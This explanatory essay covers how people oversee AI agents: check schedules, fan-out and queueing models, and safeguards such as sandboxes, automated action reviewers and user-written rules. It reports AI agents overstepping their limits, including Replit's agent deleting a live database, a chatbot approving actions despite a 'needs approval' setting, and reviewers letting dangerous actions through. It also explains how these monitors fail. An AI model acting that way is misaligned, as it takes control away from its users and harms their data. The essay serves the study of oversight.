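The researcher loses little time by moving her checks earlier. Suppose she makes three checks in six hours. If she makes them after one, three and six hours instead of two, four and six, she loses an average of 21 minutes to errors instead of 18. The earlier schedule is worth the extra 3 minutes if the agent is more likely to go wrong in the first hour, or if reading an early, short piece of work is noticeably quicker. An early check also gives her a first estimate of λ before she leaves the agent alone for three hours.

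### Actions that can't be undone

All of these schedules rely on errors doing more damage the longer they go unnoticed. That is true of the misread incomes, because each hour the agent adds more work that she will have to discard, but not of deleting the 4,000 rows without a backup, since noticing the deletion sooner wouldn't bring them back.

In the delay-time model, which maintenance engineers such as Cerone use to schedule inspections, a fault becomes detectable some time before it causes a failure. An inspection helps if it happens during this delay. If checks happen every T hours and a fault is equally likely to appear at any moment, the chance that a check falls within the delay is the delay divided by T, as long as the delay is shorter than T.

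Suppose the agent posts a draft table to a folder that colleagues in other countries use, and someone downloads it ten minutes later. If the researcher checks every two hours, she has about an 8% chance of catching the mistake in time. To be sure of catching it, she would have to check every ten minutes, and 36 checks of 6 minutes each would take more than half of the six hours. The deletion does its harm immediately, so checking more often would not prevent it.

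The square-root rule would not account for this. If a harmful action takes her a fixed 40 hours to repair, the repair time per hour of the agent's work is the same however often she checks, so it drops out of the calculation of T. A designer who raised w to reflect the seriousness of a deletion would make her check more often, and tire her, without saving any rows.

The user needs the agent to stop before certain kinds of action, rather than at set intervals. The agent can use the rule for single questions to decide when such a stop is worth the user's time. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy, but leave this for future work. Their examples include booking the wrong flight, emailing the wrong person and permanently deleting a file.

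The agent can combine the two kinds of check in one interruption. If its list of duplicates is ready at 10:40 and nothing else depends on the deletion, it can hold the request until the scheduled check at noon. The researcher will already be looking at the state of the work then, so the request will take her perhaps another half minute. If the rest of the merge depends on the deletion, the agent should ask at the next breakpoint.

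Someone still has to decide which actions the agent should stop for, and people may judge risk differently. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. It called 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer and 45 as a cautious one. Much of that disagreement was about ordinary development work, such as installing a package. The researcher can avoid most of it by asking only whether she could undo each kind of action if she found out about it at the next check.

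## How many agents one person can oversee

The schedules so far are for a researcher with one agent. If the merge goes well, she may start a second agent on last year's survey and a third on her statistical code, and they will need her at different times. Roboticists had the same problem with robots that could drive themselves only for a while, and they devised a simple formula for how many one person can manage.

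### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep usefully at work, is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

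*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the formula by counting how many interactions fit into one robot's neglect time. If three fit, the person can attend to three other robots while the first one runs, so she can manage four.

Suppose each of the researcher's agents works for 54 minutes before it needs her. If a designer counts only the 1.5 minutes before she sends her answer, the formula gives 37 agents. With the full 6 minutes, it gives 10. Ten agents would take all her time, because each takes 6 minutes of every hour, and leave none for writing her paper. Three agents would leave her 42 minutes of each hour to write.

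Someone who only supervises agents has to remember or work out what each agent was doing before she can answer it, so the lower figure may be too low for her even though she has no paper to get back into. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. They think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

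A longer neglect time isn't always better. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so a person can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done. Better autonomy can also make instructions harder to write. If an agent ran for 108 minutes but needed 12 minutes of the researcher's time at each stop, its fan-out would still be 10.

The formula also assumes that the robots are identical and don't affect each other's work. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. An agent that needs the researcher every 5 minutes fails this test if she has even one other agent whose questions take her 6 minutes to answer. Agents that share a task may also affect each other's work. If she gave each of the eight countries' files to a separate agent, her answer about refusals in one file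 might change what the other seven agents should do, and she would have no file for a ninth agent.

### What people managed in experiments

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. They first measured neglect time by putting robots at random places in the maze and timing how long each kept moving towards a goal. This overestimated how long people left robots alone, because people redirected robots early when they saw dead ends coming, and set nearby goals when they didn't trust a robot to find its own way. They switched to activity time, which runs from one instruction until the robot stops making progress or gets another instruction, and divided it by interaction time to get fan-out. The correction probably applies to agents too, since a nervous principal will check on an agent long before it needs her. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson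 and colleagues (2025) proposed a model that they report is more accurate than earlier ones, which commonly rely on neglect time.

In Olsen and Wood's main experiments, groups of eight people raced for cash prizes to find ten targets, with 18 robots each. The table shows the average number of robots they kept moving at once.

| Type of robot | 35% of the maze blocked | 22% blocked |
|---|---|---|
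| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

More capable robots and easier mazes increased fan-out, while a poor interface reduced it. When Olsen and Wood shrank the display so that people had to scroll around the harder maze, average fan-out for the best robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0. Motivation also mattered, since some participants in earlier tests, who were paid but not racing, kept fewer robots going than they clearly could have.

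These figures tend to overstate how many AI agents one person can oversee. They count any moving robot as working, and by that measure an agent processing misread incomes would count too. The robots also did no damage when they went to the wrong part of the maze.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that people in earlier simulations had controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles did for themselves. They argue that the basic formula is too optimistic because vehicles also wait for attention. A vehicle may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. They add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

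fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each of the researcher's agents waited 6 minutes on average before she got to it, her fan-out would fall from 10 to 5.5. If they waited 12 minutes, it would fall to 4.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking targets. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, came from people not realizing that an aircraft needed them. Some forgot to fire on a target and left the aircraft circling.

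More help from the software did not always shorten the waits. One version pointed out busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. Its users spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they neglected their four aircraft and couldn't control them effectively. In the most automated version, the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. That version had the smallest fall in predicted fan-out, 36%. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

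An agent that stops to ask is easier to notice than a circling aircraft because it sends an alert. An agent that goes wrong without detecting the error sends no alert, which is closer to what the controllers missed. Cummings and Mitchell's formula also gives a conservative estimate, since the researcher can answer one agent while another waits. A queueing model accounts for this overlap more precisely.

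### How queues form

The figure of ten agents is based on each one needing the researcher just as she finishes with the previous one. In practice, two agents may ask within a minute of each other after a quiet half hour. The second agent then has to wait, even though she was free to answer questions earlier.

The simplest queueing model makes these assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random moments, at a steady average rate.
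- One person deals with them one at a time, in order, and takes no breaks.
- Each request takes 6 minutes on average, and the time varies widely at random (it follows an exponential distribution).

If s is the average time a request takes and u is the share of her time that requests take up, the average time from the request to the end of her dealing with it is:

total time = s / (1 − u)

| Share of her time taken up | Requests per hour | Total time for a request |
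|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 12 minutes |
| 70% | 7 | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 8 | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 60 minutes |

Going from eight requests an hour to nine adds only 6 minutes of work but doubles the total time for each request. Part of this increase comes from assuming that some requests take much longer than others. If every request took exactly 6 minutes, the total would be 9 minutes when she was busy half the time and 33 minutes when she was busy 90% of the time.

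The model also exaggerates the delays because it assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue is. An agent that has stopped to wait for an answer asks nothing more. Engineers use a variant of the model for one mechanic who looks after several machines, and it fits the researcher better. If N agents each work for 54 minutes on average between requests, and those stretches also vary at random, the share of the time when all of them are working is:

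q = (9^N / N!) / (1 + 9 + 9²/2! + … + 9^N / N!)

Requests take up 1 − q of her time, and on average 9(1 − q) agents are working, where 9 is 54 divided by 6.

| Agents | Share of her time taken up | Agents working, on average | Total time for a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 29% | 2.6 | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 48% | 4.3 | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 7.5 | 18 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 8.8 | 38 minutes |

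With ten agents, two or three are usually idle. Adding five more would increase the number working by only 1.3 and leave her almost no free time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. On these numbers, she would pass 70% with her eighth agent.

She would want fewer agents than that if she also meant to write. With five, she would still have about half her time for the paper, but in stretches that averaged 11 minutes before the next request. With three, they would average 18 minutes. She could lengthen the stretches by holding requests until a breakpoint and answering several together, though the agents would wait longer. This would save time because the 6 minutes each request takes include getting back into the paper, which she would then do only once per batch.

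### People running several AI agents

The best figures on people running agents in parallel come from AI companies studying their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. One agent per person running day and night would produce almost the same ratio, so it doesn't show that each person was overseeing three agents at once. The ratio is also an average across researchers whose use varied widely. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000.

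OpenAI also reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. That count uses each day's peak and includes subagents, which an agent starts on its own and which may never contact the person. So the figures don't measure how many agents one person can supervise well.

OpenAI found that more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help. So long tasks often still need a person, which limits how many she can run at once. We can't work out a neglect time from this finding, because OpenAI doesn't report how many times people stepped in or how long the agents ran.

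He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happens when people have to check what agents produce. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

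By the end, AI tools were writing about 90% of the pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many as in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The reviewing changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
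| Commented on by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for careful reading. If the shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the company had about two thirds more pull requests with human comments than before, and about nine times as many that no person had reviewed.

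He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Either the automated tools caught enough errors, or much of the earlier human review had caught little. But these measures miss defects that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also had new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may get worse results.

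### Approving each step or watching the work

People change how they supervise an agent as they use it for longer. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

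Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the work, but instead of approving each step, they watch and step in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible use of attention, since the testers who had to approve commands one by one blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the models and the product were improving at the same time, so the results don't show that lighter supervision was harmless.

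Claude Code also stops its own work to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not ask at the right moments, and users would still have to watch for mistakes it hasn't noticed.

The other possibility is that people are supervising less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They still left about 91% of turns alone. Across all users, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they interrupt about 3 turns in 100 to supply context or corrections.

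That figure understates how much they supervise. Most turns are short, and reading the result and then sending a correction doesn't count as an interruption. The rise from 5% to 9% is also hard to interpret. Users may be watching more skilfully, or they may be giving the agent harder tasks where it makes more mistakes, as Anthropic acknowledges. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to plant errors in agents' work and count how many the people watching catch, as Anthropic did with permission prompts.

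People do seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. In a separate sample of customers' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and tended to overcount human involvement, so the true shares are probably lower. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That explains why people stop approving each step, but it doesn't show whether they watch the agent instead.

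Which account is right probably depends on how many agents a person oversees. Someone with one coding agent can follow its output and test the result, and watching is likely to catch more mistakes than clicking "allow". With five agents, she can watch at most one at a time and loses track of the other four. The drone controllers supervised only four aircraft, with little else to do but answer a commander's occasional questions, and they still overlooked aircraft that needed their attention. At the company He and colleagues studied, people kept up with the extra volume mainly by approving more without comment and leaving more to the automated tools. The evidence that watching works comes mostly from software, which is unusually easy to test, whereas the researcher can't check the incomes in her merged table by running it.

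Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override or stop them. After a postponement reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the article applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

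He and colleagues advise companies to plan for reviewing code as they plan for writing it, by deciding in advance which changes may go through without a person reading them and keeping track of what nobody has read. The researcher could do the same with her agents, for example by reading everything that touches the income columns and letting another agent reformat her bibliography unread. If reading everything on her list takes longer than the time she has set aside, she has too many agents, even if none of them is waiting for her.

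## Ways to need fewer check-ins

A researcher with too many agents can shut some down or reduce how often each one needs her. Every way of reducing check-ins replaces her answer with something else, such as a fixed limit, a second program or the agent's own guess. This saves her attention, but she has to accept the substitute's mistakes.

### What agent products use

In their May 2026 survey of 21 agent systems on the market, Wang and colleagues counted how many offered each of five ways to keep an agent from going beyond what its user wants.

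| Method | What the person does | Systems offering it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope | Chooses which folders, services or websites the agent may use | 16 |
| Approval during the work | Allows or refuses actions as they come up | 15 |
| Written rules | States in advance what the agent may and may not do | 14 |
| Trust labels | Marks which sources of data the agent may rely on | 0 |
| Automated check against the request | Nothing, because a second model judges whether each action fits what the user asked for | 0 |

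They argue that companies working independently all kept a person involved because automated judgment was not reliable enough. The zero in the last row was soon out of date, because their count runs to April 2026 and OpenAI released an automated reviewer for Codex late that month. In August, Anthropic made its own reviewer, auto mode, the default on most Claude Code plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

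### Limits fixed in advance

A sandbox lets an agent work freely within set limits. The one described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) lets the agent change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. The sandbox needs both limits, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send private files out, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to reach something outside these limits.

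Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts in its internal use, though it doesn't explain how it measured this. The same reduction would cut the researcher's 60 prompts to about ten. If one of those is the request to delete 4,000 rows from the shared database, she has more reason to read them, because one prompt in ten matters instead of one in 60.

Sandbox boundaries often fit badly. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox was too strict for the work, too loose to protect the files inside it, or both. When a strict sandbox blocked tests and builds, the software offered to run the command outside it, and repeated offers pushed people to turn the sandbox off. Boundaries that are too loose are worse. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of a company's live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to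 production systems during development work.

A sandbox also doesn't prevent damage inside it. The researcher's agent could misread the monthly incomes without leaving the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent with any network access can leak what it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can change it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company prefers fixed limits to relying only on prompts or the model's judgment, but revised its designs after failures at the boundaries and along routes it had permitted.

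### Software that reviews the actions

An automated reviewer can approve or block actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading a file needs no review, and neither does editing one inside the project, since the user can inspect and reverse the edit later. A second model judges most other actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower pass reconsiders only those. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the quick pass alone would have stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two together stopped 0.4%.

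When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way or asks the user. A needless block therefore usually delays the agent without taking any of the user's time. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's auto-review stops to ask a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does. In their example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the proportions depend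 on the work and the settings.

In their makers' own tests, the reviewers missed between under 1% and about 17% of dangerous actions. The highest miss rate comes from only 52 cases, but those were real cases of Anthropic's agent overstepping its instructions, while most of the others were artificial. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

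Independent tests have found worse results. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing systems on tasks where a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files. Between about a third and nearly all of those tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. The paper promotes a rival method, and its test of auto mode used a different model as the reviewer. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave auto mode deliberately ambiguous requests, and auto mode missed a much larger share of the actions that went too far than it had in Anthropic's own tests. Neither set of tasks resembles an ordinary day's work, so the results can't show how often the researcher's reviewer would fail, but they do show that it fails most when the request is vague or the command hides what it does.

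Even so, auto mode blocked far more of the planted commands than Anthropic's testers did, and its block rate stayed level through long sessions while the testers' rate fell.

### Rules written by the user

A user can also settle questions in advance by setting rules. Yan tested how well this works with the third group in an August 2026 experiment. Before the simulated day began, the group's 35 members chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. The agent then attempted the same 18 actions as in the other two groups, including the seven that went beyond the request.

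| | Approved every action | Saw only what an automated reviewer passed on | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The agent completed 94.1% of the necessary actions in the group that approved everything and 96.9% in the group with the automated reviewer. Yan reports that completion stayed high among the rule-writers too, but they each let through about 1.4 more excessive actions than the people who approved everything. That difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, while the difference between the rule-writers and the group with the automated reviewer did not.

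Most of the rules postponed the decision, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. Every attempt to read private information that day was excessive, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so readily. Those who chose "never" saw no prompts of that kind, so those who did see them may have been more permissive. That could explain the high approval rate, but not why the group as a whole blocked less. Yan also added people to this group after the first round of random assignment, though the result was similar without them.

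Rules should save more time over a longer period because people write them only once. The rule-writers spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, so on a second identical day they would save about 45 seconds compared with approving everything. That saving doesn't justify 1.4 more unwanted actions a day.

More specific rules may do better. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested how well 23 models applied 28 rules to 2,643 invented actions. When each rule came with examples of what it did and didn't cover, all 23 models caught more violations and 21 raised fewer false alarms. One model's needless interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of harmless actions. Beno works for a vendor of approval software, and no people took part in the study. For the researcher, "ask before deleting rows" might become "you may delete exact copies of a row, but ask before deleting a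 person who appears in two survey years."

### One approval for a whole plan

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one. Suppose the merge would need 20 permission prompts, and each would take two minutes of the researcher's time, including getting back to her paper. Reading a plan for ten minutes before she starts writing would save her half an hour. She is also more likely to object, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

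The plan can't cover what the agent hasn't found yet, such as the zeros, which nobody knew about when the job began. Wang and colleagues make the same point about permissions, which users can't fully specify at the start because new sub-goals appear as an agent works. An automated reviewer may also read her approval more broadly than she intended. If she approves a step called "remove duplicates", the reviewer could take that as permission to delete the 4,000 rows. Anthropic found that this kind of mistake was behind most of its reviewer's misses. The agent should therefore check with her when it departs from the plan, and before any step whose effect the plan didn't spell out.

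### Carrying on unless told otherwise

An agent can state what it will do if nobody replies and work on something else in the meantime, as in the rewritten question about the zeros. This mainly saves the agent's time, since it doesn't have to wait for an answer. The researcher saves less, because a question takes her attention even if she decides not to answer it.

Silence is weak evidence that she agrees, because she may never have seen the question. The default has to be one she could live with if she found out about it at the next check. She could live with the agent treating the zeros as refusals and keeping a copy of the original column, but not with it deleting the rows.

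Yan suggests something similar for reversible actions, but didn't test it. The action goes ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels it, and the user can undo it later. A countdown of a few seconds would help someone watching the screen, but the researcher is writing her paper, so only the undo would help her.

### Changes that can be undone

When a mistake is quick to reverse, many questions aren't worth asking. In the earlier example, the agent's guess has a 70% chance of being right, the researcher's answer has a 95% chance, and a check-in takes 6 minutes, so asking saves time only if a wrong guess would take her more than 24 minutes to fix. If the agent keeps the original column and a record of every step that used it, the repair takes 10 minutes instead of 60, so the agent should guess and tell her at the next scheduled check.

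Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes this possible for most work on files. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and it saves the state after each command so that the agent can return to an earlier one. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but they needed the user less often with it.

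Wu and colleagues use the same idea before approval. Their system runs each command in a sandbox and records what it did. A model judges those effects against the user's request, and the system then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with hidden damage, compared with at least 35% for the existing systems, and the system blocked only 1% of matching harmless tasks.

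Both methods work only within the machine. Wu and colleagues cut off outside connections while a command runs, because nobody can take back a file once it has been sent. Reviewing afterwards can also fail when there is too much to review. If the researcher comes back to 300 changes, she may accept them all unread, as reviewers did with many of the extra pull requests in the study by He and colleagues.

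### Remembering earlier answers

An agent that remembers answers doesn't have to ask the same thing twice. In the experiments with interruption budgets, checking new questions against a record of old ones cut the demand on people's attention by a further 13%. But a new case can look like an old one and need a different answer. If the agent learned from the Chile file that zeros mean people refused to answer, and applied that to a country where zeros mean no income, it would remove the poorest people from the data without asking.

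Remembered permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues note that clicks on "always allow" keep widening what an agent may do, and that current products have no systematic way to narrow it again. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found that users of one, Claude Cowork, could not withdraw its access to a folder during a session, and that it still had the access when they reopened an old session.

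Yan proposes that after a user gives several similar answers, the software suggest a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For instance, the rule could allow messages to one colleague but still have the software ask about new recipients. The researcher could similarly limit her answer about the zeros by telling the agent that it applies only to Chile.

### When people stop looking

With all of these methods, people may stop checking because they believe something else is doing it. Suppose the automated reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, and the researcher, following the work, would catch 60% of those in time. Together they would miss about 7%. If she stops following the work because the reviewer is there, 17% will get through. Someone who was already clicking "allow" without reading loses almost no protection by relying on the software, so the risk is mainly to people who had been paying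 attention.

The evidence for this is indirect. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as automated review spread, but the volume of work was also growing. In Yan's experiment, people felt equally in control under all three designs, although the rule-writers blocked the fewest excessive actions. Feeling in control is therefore a poor guide to how well people are protected.

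Permission settings can also mislead users. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "needs approval" and found that the chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling them. A user with that setting would reasonably believe that no such action happened without her approval.

She may also misjudge what the software checks for. Auto mode checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It wouldn't catch the agent reading monthly incomes as yearly ones, because adding up the wrong numbers isn't dangerous in that sense. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security and doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox. The researcher should keep her scheduled checks on the merged table however good the reviewer becomes.

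### What developers tell their agents

Developers also write general guidance on when a model should stop and ask. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude advises Claude to look for ways to avoid delays from waiting for people on long tasks, such as asking a question while continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

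Under the late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should weigh the burden of interrupting the user against the harm a wrong assumption could do. It should raise important side effects before critical decisions, because they are often hard to reverse afterwards. For more independent work, the user and the model should agree on a scope that includes when the model has to pause.

An agent needs to consider both its own waiting time and the interruption to the researcher. Otherwise, it could send her a question every ten minutes as long as it always had other work to do while waiting, or hold back a question that had stopped all its work to avoid interrupting her.

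The companies' products take a similar approach. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that frequent approvals keep a user from starting a large task and walking away, and Trębacz and colleagues consider stopping every few minutes a large loss of productivity. Under OpenAI's *Auto-review*, if the reviewer refuses an action, the agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask. Neither company's general guidance specifies how many questions are too many. Under either company's guidance, the researcher's agent should ask about the zeros while it works on the other seven files, and stop before it deletes the 4,000 rows.
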